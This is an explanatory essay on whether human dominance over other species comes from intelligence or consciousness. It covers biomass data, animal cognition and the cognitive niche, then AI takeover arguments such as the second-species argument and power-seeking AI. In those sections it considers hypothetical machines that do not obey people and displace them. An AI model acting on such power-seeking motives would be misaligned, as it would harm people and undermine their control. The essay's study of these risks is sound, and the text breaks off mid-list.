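# Whether human dominance over other species comes from intelligence or from consciousness

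## What dominance, intelligence and consciousness mean

Humans control what happens to most other large animals. They farm some, hunt others, set land aside for a few and build over the habitats of many more. No other animal has that kind of control over humans. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about why. Many attribute it to intelligence, while others point to consciousness or to the way humans learn from one another and cooperate in large groups.

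The question also matters for machines, because a machine might be intelligent without being conscious. If intelligence is enough for dominance, an unconscious machine more intelligent than people could come to dominate them. This is the worry behind the second-species argument, which holds that more intelligent machines would stand to humans as humans stand to other animals. If dominance requires consciousness, such a machine could not dominate people. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and argues that, to a first approximation, the danger from a machine rises only with its intelligence. The paper allows that consciousness might make a machine safer by giving it empathy with people, or more dangerous if the most advanced abilities turn out to require consciousness.

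### Measures of dominance

Biologists can measure a species' success in several ways, which produce different rankings. Humans make up a very small share of life by biomass, the total mass of a group's living members. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of every kingdom of life. It counts only carbon so that differences in water content don't distort the comparison. The total is about 550 gigatons (billion tonnes) of carbon. The table shows some of the paper's figures, with an estimate for ants from *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022).

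| Group | Biomass (gigatons of carbon) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 |
| Ants | 0.012 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 |

Humans make up about a hundredth of one per cent of Earth's biomass, and a single species of krill nearly matches them. The estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but bacteria would still far outweigh humans. Schultheiss and colleagues pooled 489 field studies and estimated that there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, with about a fifth of human biomass, though people have often said that ants weigh as much as humanity. The estimate leaves out some groups, such as subterranean ants, for lack of data.

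Livestock outweigh people, but their numbers depend on human decisions about breeding and slaughter, so mass alone is a poor guide to control. Changes in mass can be more informative. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the biomass of all mammals since 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), they found that wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while humans and their domesticated animals rose from about 200 million tonnes to 1,100 million. (These are tonnes of body weight and do not compare directly with the carbon figures.) Nautilus (2025) reports that wild animals went from around half of all mammal mass to roughly 5 per cent. The nineteenth-century estimates are weaker than the recent ones, and a press release on the study, Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025),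 advises caution about them.

Estimates for earlier periods are even weaker. Bar-On and colleagues put the total mass of wild land mammals today at about a seventh of what it was before the extinctions of large animals that began some 50,000 years ago. They also warned that prehuman values are very hard to estimate. Many media and campaigning organisations have ignored this warning, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*.

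Humans rank much higher by geographic range. They have colonised every continent (Klotz 2026, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*) and settled deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands. But microbes such as cyanobacteria are also abundant worldwide, and they have a strong claim to rank first by effect on habitats because they put the oxygen into the atmosphere. Ants dig up as much as 13 tons of soil per hectare in a year. Bar-On and colleagues cite an estimate that human activity has roughly halved the total mass of plants. Estimates of how much land people have changed depend on what counts as change. *Holistic understanding of contemporary ecosystems requires integration of data* gives a deliberately conservative figure of 29 per cent of the land surface "significantly modified", while *Circling the drain* gives 70 per cent of the land that plants could occupy as "altered".

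Another possible measure of dominance is biomass movement, which is a group's total mass multiplied by the distance it travels in a year. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the figure for humans is over 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Klotz prefers to measure dominance by how long a lineage lasts, which puts humans near the bottom.

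A comparison with machines needs a different measure of dominance, based on who prevails in a conflict. In this sense, ecological dominance is the degree to which one species decides what happens to other species and their habitats, especially when their needs conflict with its own. Human dominance by this measure is hard to dispute, at least among large animals. *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals* counts 301 species of land mammal that hunting threatens with extinction, while no land mammal poses a similar threat to humanity.

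Whaling is an example of humans deciding what happens to other species. The total mass of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes in 1850 to 40 million, mainly because of industrial hunting, and a full ban on commercial hunting of the great whales followed in 1986. Humans caused the decline and chose when to stop. Cyanobacteria changed the planet more deeply than whalers did, but they had no way to change course. Humans have much more dominance in this sense over elephants and tuna than over rats, mosquitoes and the bacteria that cause disease.

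### Intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, whether animal, person or machine. They first surveyed some 70 existing definitions and listed the common features in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks their definition among those closest to a consensus.

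Legg and Hutter also defined the idea mathematically. Their measure covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, each of which gives the agent a limited amount of reward for doing well. It adds up the reward the agent can expect in each environment, giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An agent that does very well at one task and fails at everything else gets a low total. The measure is purely theoretical, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, but it shows that a practical test should try to measure breadth as well as skill.

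Psychologists often use "intelligence" in a narrower sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that scores on mental tests reflect one general factor, which psychologists now write as *g*, together with abilities specific to each task. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical summary of what their scores share. It describes differences within a tested group. So does IQ, which Legg and Hutter set aside for their purposes because it only places a person relative to other people. If every human became twice as capable overnight, the average IQ would still be 100. A theory of *g* can therefore explain why one person outperforms another without explaining why humans outperform chimpanzees.

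Other psychologists have described intelligence as several separate abilities. Louis Thurstone named seven, including verbal fluency and spatial visualisation, and Howard Gardner's longer list includes musical and interpersonal intelligence. Pothos and Widdows (2025) explain in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that this view is compatible with a general intelligence if the specific abilities sit beneath the general one in a hierarchy. But separate abilities make it harder to rank species on a single scale. A pigeon can find its way home over more than 100 kilometres, which few people could do unaided, and dogs are good at reading human gestures. Pothos and Widdows note that animals have many of the listed abilities to some degree, so we cannot tell from the list alone what sets humans apart.

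Legg and Hutter's definition suits a comparison across species and machines best, but it risks being circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and dominance is getting one's way when goals conflict, then "humans dominate because they are intelligent" comes close to "humans get their way because they are good at getting their way". The claim has content only if researchers can measure intelligence separately from dominance, for instance by giving individuals unfamiliar problems. Discussing animal tests, Legg and Hutter make the related point that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

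The meaning of intelligence also depends on whether the agent is a person or a society. Thousands of people contribute to a vaccine or a power station, each understanding a fraction of it, and Pothos and Widdows link human achievement to such "communities of knowledge". Culture is part of intelligence if the agent is the whole society, but it becomes a rival explanation of human dominance if the agent is a single person, as in Legg and Hutter's list of features. The individual reading is more useful here because it allows the two explanations to be tested against each other.

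### Consciousness

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not mention experience. An agent could in principle score well whether or not it felt anything, so consciousness needs its own definitions, and the word has several meanings.

Suppose a woman upstairs smells burning toast. What it is like for her to smell it is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. She can also use the information that something is burning to say "the toast", reason that the toaster has jammed and run downstairs. This is access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anyone feels it. When she realizes that she herself put the bread in and forgot it, she shows self-awareness, which is awareness of herself as distinct from other things and people. If she relives the morning when the smoke alarm woke the whole house and imagines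 the same thing happening tomorrow, she has autonoetic consciousness, which is awareness of herself as existing through time.

She may also be unsure whether the smell is toast or faulty wiring, and know that she is unsure. Psychologists call this monitoring of one's own mental states metacognition.

These can exist separately, at least in theory. VanRullen argues that most recent AI systems already have something like access consciousness, since the output of one computation serves as the input to others, but that this does not show whether they feel anything. He also gives little weight to a chatbot calling itself "I", because its training encourages it to do so. Apart from such superficial cases, he treats self-awareness as part of phenomenal consciousness, as the experience of being the subject of a thought. Separating self-awareness from phenomenal consciousness is more practical for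 studying animals, because an experiment can test whether an animal distinguishes itself from others without settling what, if anything, that is like for the animal.

The claim about dominance also depends on which kind of consciousness is meant. Access consciousness and autonoetic consciousness have obvious uses, such as flexible action and planning, so a species with more of either might gain an advantage. The use of phenomenal consciousness, or feeling, is much less clear, and the advantages of planning do not show that feeling is important.

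### How researchers infer ability from behaviour

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports, for example, that kea, a New Zealand parrot, solve problems by statistical inference and that magic tricks deceive Eurasian jays. Researchers cannot ask animals how they reached an answer, so they have to infer the process from behaviour. The encyclopedia's *Animal Cognition* concludes from the field's record that sophisticated-looking behaviour can have a simple cause.

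In associative learning, an animal comes to connect one event with another, or an action with a reward. The classic case is a dog that belonged to Conwy Lloyd Morgan, the British psychologist who did much to found the discipline. The dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Halina (2026) recounts in *Morgan's Canon* that the dog first lifted the latch and escaped by accident, and that this eventually became a habit. A passer-by who saw him open the gate might have thought he understood latches.

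Experimenters try to rule out the possibility that an animal has solved a problem through learned rewards or familiar cues rather than understanding. They can present a problem the animal has never met and score only the first attempt, before any reward could have taught it the answer. They can also change the colour, position or shape of the apparatus while keeping the underlying problem the same, so that the animal must grasp the principle to succeed instead of relying on a familiar cue. Each control excludes a particular simple explanation, but critics can usually propose another.

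In 1894, Morgan published the rule that others named Morgan's canon, which is that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Most people now read this as a preference for simple explanations. Halina shows that this preference is less helpful than it sounds, because "simple" might mean the fewest mental processes or the fewest evolutionary changes, and these can favor different explanations. Because chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, the hypothesis that they share human-like causal learning may need fewer evolutionary changes, even though it credits them with more mental processes. Morgan himself warned that an explanation is not true just because it is simple.

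Several philosophers reject Morgan's Canon, including Fitzpatrick in *Against Morgan's Canon*, who grants that it still has significant influence on the field. A modest version of the principle survives the criticism fairly well. Nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish, are capable of associative learning. When researchers know that a species has this ability, they have good reason to rule it out as an explanation for a behavior before crediting the animal with anything more elaborate.

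Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as passed ones, because an animal can fail for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Humans design the tests, and Legg and Hutter warn that these may favour human senses, movements and motives. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through other senses, so a rat that fails a visual puzzle may be able to solve the same puzzle with scents. Experimenters also cannot explain the goal to an animal, so they usually reward the right behaviour with food. The animal then has to work out what the task is as well as solve it, and a failure does not show which of these it found too hard. An animal may also fail because it is frightened or not hungry. A failure is stronger evidence that the task is too hard for the animal if it succeeds at an easier version with the same apparatus and reward.

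Setting a strict standard for success and readily accepting failure at face value both lead researchers to underrate animals. The mental gap between humans and other species may therefore look wider than it is, which favours any account that depends on such a gap.

### The three explanations

The first explanation is that humans dominate because individual humans are more intelligent than other animals, and so better at achieving their goals in a wide range of environments. The second is that humans have a kind or degree of consciousness that other animals lack, and this lets humans do things no other animal can. The third is that humans learn from one another, improve their skills over generations and cooperate in large numbers, so a group can do things that none of its members could have worked out alone.

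## The view that intelligence made humans dominant

People who worry about advanced AI often start from the claim that intelligence made humans dominant, because the second-species argument depends on it. The research group AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, breaks the argument into three premises:

1. Humans control the world, and can drive other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it, and the reason is that humans are more cognitively capable.
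2. If a new "species" surpasses humans in these abilities, people will no longer decide what happens in the future, and most of the future's value will disappear.
3. AI will become that species.

Few people dispute that humans usually get the land. The claim about why they get it is more open to dispute, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If the reason is something other than cognitive ability, a machine could be far more capable than people and still lack whatever gave people control.

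The second premise also needs more argument. Losing control would remove most of the future's value only if the machines wanted something very different from what people want, and whether an intelligent machine would want control at all is a separate question. In his version of the argument, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, says humans might become only the second most powerful species if AIs "don't want to obey us".

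The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls the same worry the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) also credits high intelligence with making humans one of the most successful species.

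In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to kill off humanity, and that humans can be killed, but that neither managed it because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. He was replying to the suggestion that people could switch off a dangerous machine. Pound for pound, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of apes now depends more on what humans do than on what apes do.

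Bostrom also considers the idea that technology explains human power. He accepts technology as the immediate cause but looks for a deeper cause in the brain. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only about 250,000 generations ago. Because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, he infers that the differences between the two brains can't be very complicated. On his account, these fairly minor changes took the human lineage from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. This is a good argument that some change in the mind was necessary, but it doesn't show which change. A small improvement in how well people learn from one another would also fit these facts, and would favour the explanation from culture.

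*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a more careful version of this view. Carlsmith points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples of the control humans have over their environment, and he thinks something about human minds is central to that control. By "intelligence" he means a "loose cluster of abilities" such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. People transform the world collectively, using these abilities within the culture and technology they inherit. Carlsmith grants that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. His cluster also includes cooperation, which the culture explanation treats as part of a rival cause.

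Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence isn't enough to give one species control over another. AI Impacts makes a similar point about elephants and moths. Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build intelligent machines. He draws a more modest conclusion than the second-species argument does, which is that people should be extremely cautious about creating agents much more intelligent than themselves, because intelligent agents can transform their surroundings in pursuit of their objectives.

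### The cognitive niche

Thinking could give one species power over another in other ways besides planning around threats. The anthropologists Tooby and DeVore (1987) proposed in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling* that humans entered a "cognitive niche", a way of living off other organisms by working out how to get past their defences.

Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that is better off keeping it. The psychologist Steven Pinker describes the resulting arms race in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Prey animals evolve speed, armour or stealth, and plants evolve poisons and bitter tastes. The animals that eat them evolve greater speed, or livers that break down the poisons, and this favours still better defences. Both sides change over many generations.

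An organism's defences are largely genetic and stay fixed during its lifetime, but a person can invent a new attack in an afternoon. Tooby and DeVore call these "surprise" attacks, meaning sequences of actions that the prey's ancestors never faced and so never evolved to resist. Evolution can also produce a new form of attack only if each small step benefits the attacker, whereas a person can carry out a long series of steps that bring a benefit only at the end.

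Tooby and DeVore call the ability behind human dominance causal intelligence, which means building models of cause and effect and using them to predict the results of actions. They argue that flexible behaviour alone is not enough, since an animal could do an endless number of new things and nearly all of them would be useless or harmful. An animal with a causal model can rule out most of the bad options before it acts.

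Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, as described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Armadillos shelter a few feet underground in long burrows with more than one exit, which is a good defence against a predator that waits at one hole. The hunters overcome this defence with a chain of inferences.

| What the hunters do | What they have to know or infer |
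|---|---|
| Look for a cloud of insects at the entrance | These insects gather only at burrows in use |
| Burn crust from old termite nests at the entrance and fan the smoke inside | This fuel burns slowly and gives off heavy smoke, which will spread through the tunnels and suffocate an animal |
| Watch for smoke rising elsewhere and seal those holes with dirt | Smoke escapes wherever a tunnel reaches the surface, so it reveals the other exits |
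| Put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement | A sound from below shows where the hidden animal is |
| If digging fails, push a knotted vine down the tunnel, twirl it and listen | The vine follows the tunnel, so the noise of the knot marks a point above it |
| Break the vine off at the entrance and lay it on the ground along the line of the burrow | The length of the vine shows how far in the knot had reached |

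Chagnon reported the hunters using the vine on one occasion, after they had dug several holes without success. They then dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo at the first attempt, dead from the smoke. Several of these steps achieve nothing alone. Sealing the exits, for instance, helps only if the hunters also fill the burrow with smoke. Armadillos might eventually evolve a defence against smoke, but too late to help the ones being hunted now.

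Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. One of them apparently thought of the vine on the spot, but it is unclear from the account who discovered that termite crust makes the best fuel, or how many failures came first. Pinker also cites research on hunter-gatherers in which men produced fewer calories than they ate until age 18, and their production peaked at 32. He takes this as evidence that hunting depends on knowledge. It also suggests that a good causal model takes years to acquire, and a hunter may get much of it from other people. Whiten and Erdal, in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, call the cognitive-niche answer "compelling, yet insufficient" and add cooperation and culture to it.

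The theory explains how humans can live in so many habitats, because people can work out how to live in a new place without waiting for their bodies to adapt. Pinker gives the example of the Inuit, who may have evolved some bodily adaptations to the Arctic but depend far more on parkas, kayaks and harpoons. Tooby and DeVore also use the difference in speed between invention and evolution to explain the surge of extinctions that accompanied humans into new habitats. If this difference matters, humans should have the most trouble controlling organisms that evolve quickly. This fits the fact that bacteria and mosquitoes breed fast enough to evolve resistance to drugs and insecticides within years, while elephants cannot evolve a defence against rifles in that time.

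Causal intelligence would help many animals, so the theory also has to explain why only humans developed so much of it. Tooby and DeVore answer that an animal has to be able to carry out its ideas, which requires dexterous hands. The great apes have hands and some understanding of cause and effect, but early humans also walked upright and could bring materials together from different places. Living in groups helped as well, because one individual's discovery could benefit its relatives. A large brain uses a lot of energy, which the meat available on the savannah may have helped supply. These suggestions are plausible but hard to test because, as Pinker points out, humans are so unusual that biologists can't compare species statistically to find out which conditions mattered.

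### Why consciousness seems not to matter

An armadillo in a smoke-filled burrow is in the same danger whether or not the hunters feel anything. Russell makes a similar point about machines. Suppose someone reads a program's code and finds that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, just as a chess program carries out a plan that defeats its opponent. If the reader then learns that running the code also creates a form of consciousness, the prediction stays the same, because it came from the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters", and claims that no behaviour requires consciousness.

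The example works well against film plots in which a machine becomes conscious and then turns on people, but it is less useful for explaining what made humans dominant. Being told that the program is intelligent would also make no difference to a reader who already has the full code, and Russell doesn't conclude that intelligence is irrelevant. He also starts with a program that can already carry out the plan. Someone who believes that the most advanced planning requires consciousness could accept the example and reply that any program capable of such a plan would be conscious.

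Russell's example also applies mainly to phenomenal consciousness. Someone reading the program's code could in principle find access consciousness there and use it to predict what the program will do, so access consciousness is part of the program's competence.

Tooby and DeVore are more open to a role for consciousness in human evolution. In their view, natural selection favours any inherited trait that leads an animal to behave in ways that spread its genes, even if the animal isn't knowingly pursuing that end. Reflexes, food preferences and unconscious learning can all produce such behaviour. But Tooby and DeVore allow that conscious awareness of immediate goals may have helped some species, and may have become more important as humans evolved.

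### Which abilities count

AI Impacts lists several objections to the second-species argument, including that human power comes from culture rather than individual minds. Another is that a calculator does sums better than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. The term "cognitive abilities" is also so broad that it is unclear which abilities a species needs to become dominant.

One reply is that dominance requires a broad range of abilities. A calculator does one kind of task, so it would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Bostrom emphasises the human ability to learn and plan across many domains. This explains why a calculator isn't dominant, but breadth alone is still vague, because a broad set of abilities could include many that have little to do with controlling anything.

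Carlsmith more specifically considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. These systems must also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. A calculator meets none of these conditions. Ngo is similarly concerned with AIs that surpass people at the tasks people rely on to maintain their control.

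The reply to the calculator example is a reasonable way to decide which machines to worry about, but it doesn't explain human dominance because it makes the argument circular. If the abilities that count are whichever ones bring power, then humans have power because they are good at the things that bring power.

Russell's definition of intelligence has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's, because it defines intelligence as how well an entity's actions serve its wants, given the information it has. Even the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a little intelligence by this standard, because it swims for longer when it senses that glucose is increasing. The definition suits Russell's main concern, what happens when capable machines pursue the wrong objectives, but it does little to explain why humans get their way.

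The best reply to the charge of circularity is to define intelligence by how it works. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning and remembering, and explicitly not better at "achieving objectives". Tooby and DeVore's causal intelligence is also a mechanism. An animal could have excellent models of cause and effect and still have no power over other species, perhaps because it had no hands or lived alone. The claim that causal intelligence led to dominance is therefore informative, because it could be false.

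To be informative, the claim that intelligence made humans dominant has to specify which abilities count as intelligence, and define them without reference to power, so that researchers can measure them in animals that don't dominate other species. It also has to specify whether the abilities belong to individuals or to groups. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but don't control them, so the claim also has to specify how large an advantage in intelligence a species needs, and what else it needs.

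The cognitive niche hypothesis comes closest to meeting these requirements, though it doesn't specify the size of the advantage. The claim would be that individual humans are much better than other animals at working out cause and effect in unfamiliar situations, and that this ability, combined with hands, companions and tools, lets them overcome other species' defences faster than those species can evolve new ones. It would count against this claim if apes turned out to reason about causes nearly as well as people do, or if people depended so heavily on inherited knowledge that their own reasoning added little.

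## The view that consciousness made humans dominant

Few authors defend the whole claim that consciousness made humans dominant. The memory researcher Endel Tulving came closest by crediting civilisation to a kind of consciousness that he thought only humans have. Other psychologists and philosophers credit consciousness with a particular ability, such as predicting other people or having motives, but they would need a further argument to show that this ability gave humans power over other species. Several of them are mainly interested in what an unconscious machine could not do.

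The claim is compatible with the view that intelligence made humans dominant. If people can only work out a long plan by consciously imagining its results, consciousness is part of the reason they are so good at planning.

### Awareness of one's own future

Tulving said in a lecture that civilisation exists only because people are aware of the future, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Neuroscientist analyzes human ability to look forward* (2000). He also argued in a keynote address, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, that if people could not learn from the past and apply the lessons to a possible future, the world would still be as geology and biological evolution had made it. This is close to a claim about ecological dominance, because people who build a city over a field decide what happens to everything living there. Tulving was more cautious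 elsewhere in the address, saying that awareness of the future "may have been a central driver" of culture.

The mechanism he proposed is autonoetic consciousness, which lets people imagine their own future as well as relive their past. This ability could matter in farming, for example. A hungry family in early spring can eat its last sack of grain or plant it and wait for the harvest. Someone who can imagine being hungry the following winter has a reason to plant. Food stores, wells and city walls also take effort long before they are useful.

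The link with foresight may explain why people remember particular events even though those events will never happen again. Boyle, in *Learning from the past*, describes an increasingly orthodox view that people have this kind of memory because it enables them to imagine the future.

In *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory*, Tulving supports the link with the case of a patient he calls K.C. A motorcycle accident in 1981, when K.C. was 30, left him with very unusual brain damage. His intelligence and language remained normal. He could play chess and the organ, explain the difference between stalagmites and stalactites, and say how long it takes to drive to his family's summer cottage. But he couldn't remember a single visit to the cottage, or anything else that had ever happened to him.

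Tulving gave K.C. full descriptions of events from his life, including the accidental death of his brother and a chemical spill that forced him and more than 100,000 other people out of their homes for ten days. K.C. responded just as he did to invented events, saying that he didn't remember them and that they didn't feel familiar. He also couldn't say what he was going to do later that day, or at any other time in his life. He described "the same kind of blankness" when he tried to think about the past or the future.

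K.C. lost both his memory of events and his sense of a personal future, but kept most of his other abilities. This suggests that imagining one's own future is separate from general intelligence. He could still play chess, which normally involves thinking ahead, and he understood clocks and calendars, so some kinds of planning may not need autonoetic consciousness. Someone like K.C. could know that people who eat their seed grain go hungry, even if he couldn't imagine going hungry himself. The case doesn't show whether that knowledge would be enough to make him save the grain.

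Other animals also prepare for the future. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food and squirrels store nuts, presumably without picturing the winter ahead. But evolution produced these habits slowly, and an ant colony can't decide to try a new crop. Awareness of the future might still explain why people could take up farming in so many places with so many plants.

Tulving's account also requires other animals to lack this awareness, but he claimed only that the memory system behind it is "probably unique to humans". *Mental Time Travel* reports good evidence that some animals remember the details of past events, but says awareness of oneself in time seems to exist only in humans. This difference is hard to test because an animal can't tell a researcher whether it is reliving an event.

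### Predicting and informing other people

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in books such as *The Inner Eye* (1986), proposed that introspection evolved as a way of predicting other people's behaviour. A woman who has been jealous knows what jealousy feels like and what it tempted her to do. When she meets a jealous rival, she can guess his next move from her own experience, without first working out the rules of human behaviour. This ability would help anyone who depends on alliances within a group. It would affect other species only indirectly, for instance by helping hunters work together.

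Roy Baumeister and E. J. Masicampo (2010) argue in *Conscious Thought Is for Facilitating Social and Cultural Interactions* that conscious thought has a different social role, which is to link ideas across time and prepare them for communication. A hunter might connect last year's failed hunt with the tracks he saw this morning and turn the two into a story about what went wrong. Other hunters who hear the story can then avoid the same mistake. VanRullen cites a related 2008 paper by Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall for the idea that general reasoning may depend on consciousness.

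If Baumeister and Masicampo are right, consciousness gave humans power by making culture possible, so the two may not be rival explanations. Tulving similarly thought that culture depends on awareness of the future. Treating culture as a product of consciousness makes the consciousness view harder to test, because any evidence that culture made humans dominant is compatible with it. But evidence that people can share and build on ideas without conscious thought would count against it.

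### Consciousness and motives

The philosopher John Searle argued in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that nothing can have real motives without consciousness, so an unconscious machine can't want power. Hibbard (2014) quotes the main passages in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Searle wrote that superintelligent computers won't rise up and kill people by themselves, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess without consciousness, but he thought that fear of a malicious machine makes sense only if the malice is real, which would require consciousness.

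Searle's reason was that machines compute only in relation to a conscious mind. A person adding two and two is calculating whether or not anyone else interprets it, but a pocket calculator's electrical states count as addition only because people can read them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes this argument and objects that if such circuits could produce something able to argue back, it would hardly matter what people called it. Searle made the same point about information in a reply to a critic in The New York Review of Books, saying that it exists either in conscious thought or in things, such as books, that depend on conscious minds.

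Searle didn't rule out conscious machines, but he argued that an artificial brain would have to reproduce whatever causes consciousness in a real one. Similarly, an artificial heart doesn't need muscle, but it must pump blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. Nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry a conscious machine would need.

Hibbard replies that the danger comes from a machine's behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. A self-driving car can kill someone without malice. The reply is convincing if dominance depends on who prevails in a conflict. If machines took land people needed and defeated every attempt to get it back, Searle could deny that the machines wanted the land, but people would still have lost it. To rule this out, he would have to show that an unconscious machine can't behave as though it had motives, and his argument about computation doesn't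 show that.

Searle's claim also does little to explain why humans dominate other animals. Many other animals are probably conscious, so on his view they can have real motives too, and these may be as strong as human motives.

### Conscious supremacy

Searle accepted that unconscious computers can do difficult tasks. Conscious supremacy is the hypothesis that conscious processes can carry out some computations that systems without consciousness can't complete in any practical time (Mogi, 2024, *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy*).

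The name comes from quantum supremacy. Quantum computers may solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The best known methods for ordinary computers become impractically slow as the number gets longer, while Shor's algorithm, a method for quantum computers, slows down much less. Quantum computers still can't solve problems that are impossible in principle for ordinary computers.

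Mogi suggests that the brain faces a similar problem when it combines what the eyes detect. Different circuits represent colour and shape, yet a person looking at a busy street sees a yellow Volkswagen Beetle as one object. Twenty colours and 50 shapes make 1,000 pairs, and adding 20 textures and 10 directions of movement makes 200,000 combinations. Consciousness might be an efficient way of sorting through them. Mogi suggests it might also correct errors, since nerve cells fire noisily but colours look steady. He admits that any link with error correction in quantum computers is speculative, and his hypothesis doesn't require the brain to use quantum effects.

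Mogi's wider argument begins with the tasks people do consciously. People usually need conscious thought to make an unfamiliar decision or learn a new skill, but once they have learned the skill they can use it largely without conscious thought. A learner driver thinks about each gear change, whereas an experienced driver may not notice changing gear. Mogi's candidates for conscious supremacy therefore include coping with new situations, shifting attention flexibly and making decisions that draw on several senses. He suggests that such advantages helped consciousness evolve. But the way human brains do these tasks doesn't show that other systems must do them the same way, and Mogi acknowledges that he hasn't identified any computation that is unique to consciousness.

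Mogi proposes to look for tasks that require consciousness by assuming that AI systems are unconscious and ruling out whatever they can do. The list of candidates gets shorter as the systems improve. Mogi also notes that some systems already seem to learn new skills and make decisions in new situations, and says that people might have to consider whether more advanced ones are conscious. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when a machine succeeds at a task on the list, a defender of conscious supremacy can either remove the task or say that the machine has become conscious.

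In VanRullen's version, unconscious AI systems might be unable to acquire some advanced abilities with current methods, however much training they receive. His possible examples are metacognition, concept formation, general reasoning and the ability to connect words with perception and action. If these require consciousness, progress in AI will eventually stall, and companies competing to build more capable systems will end up making them conscious, intentionally or not. Mogi would instead leave such tasks to people. VanRullen presents his version as a possible exception to his main view, that the danger from a machine doesn't depend on consciousness.

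VanRullen also suggests that the same algorithms might be necessary for both consciousness and advanced intelligence. If so, every highly intelligent system would be conscious, but the algorithms could account for all of its intelligence, with experience as a by-product.

### Ethics and the study of mind

Bostrom once defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, including general wisdom and scientific creativity, and left open whether it would be conscious. Vinding objects in *Consciousness* that an unconscious system couldn't meet this definition. Wisdom includes ethics, which involves questions such as whether reducing extreme suffering should come before everything else. Vinding argues that nobody can give informed answers to such questions without knowing what suffering is like. An unconscious system would also have no experiences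 to report, so it couldn't contribute even basic observations to the direct study of consciousness.

This is a reasonable objection to the words "practically every field", but the abilities in question have little direct connection with power. Whalers nearly wiped out several species without knowing what it is like to be a whale. To manipulate people, a machine would have to predict what they do when frightened or in pain, and it might learn this from records of how people behave. Vinding's argument matters more for power if Humphrey is right about introspection and no other way of predicting people works as well.

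Ethics could also contribute to human power by helping large groups cooperate. But people can follow shared moral rules without deeply understanding suffering, and groups that cooperate well can still treat outsiders cruelly. Vinding doesn't use consciousness to explain human power. In an essay comparing humans with chimpanzees, he emphasises language, social learning and cooperation.

### The argument and its premises

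Together, these claims suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Humans have a kind of consciousness that other animals lack.
2. This kind of consciousness makes certain abilities possible.
3. Those abilities made humans dominant.
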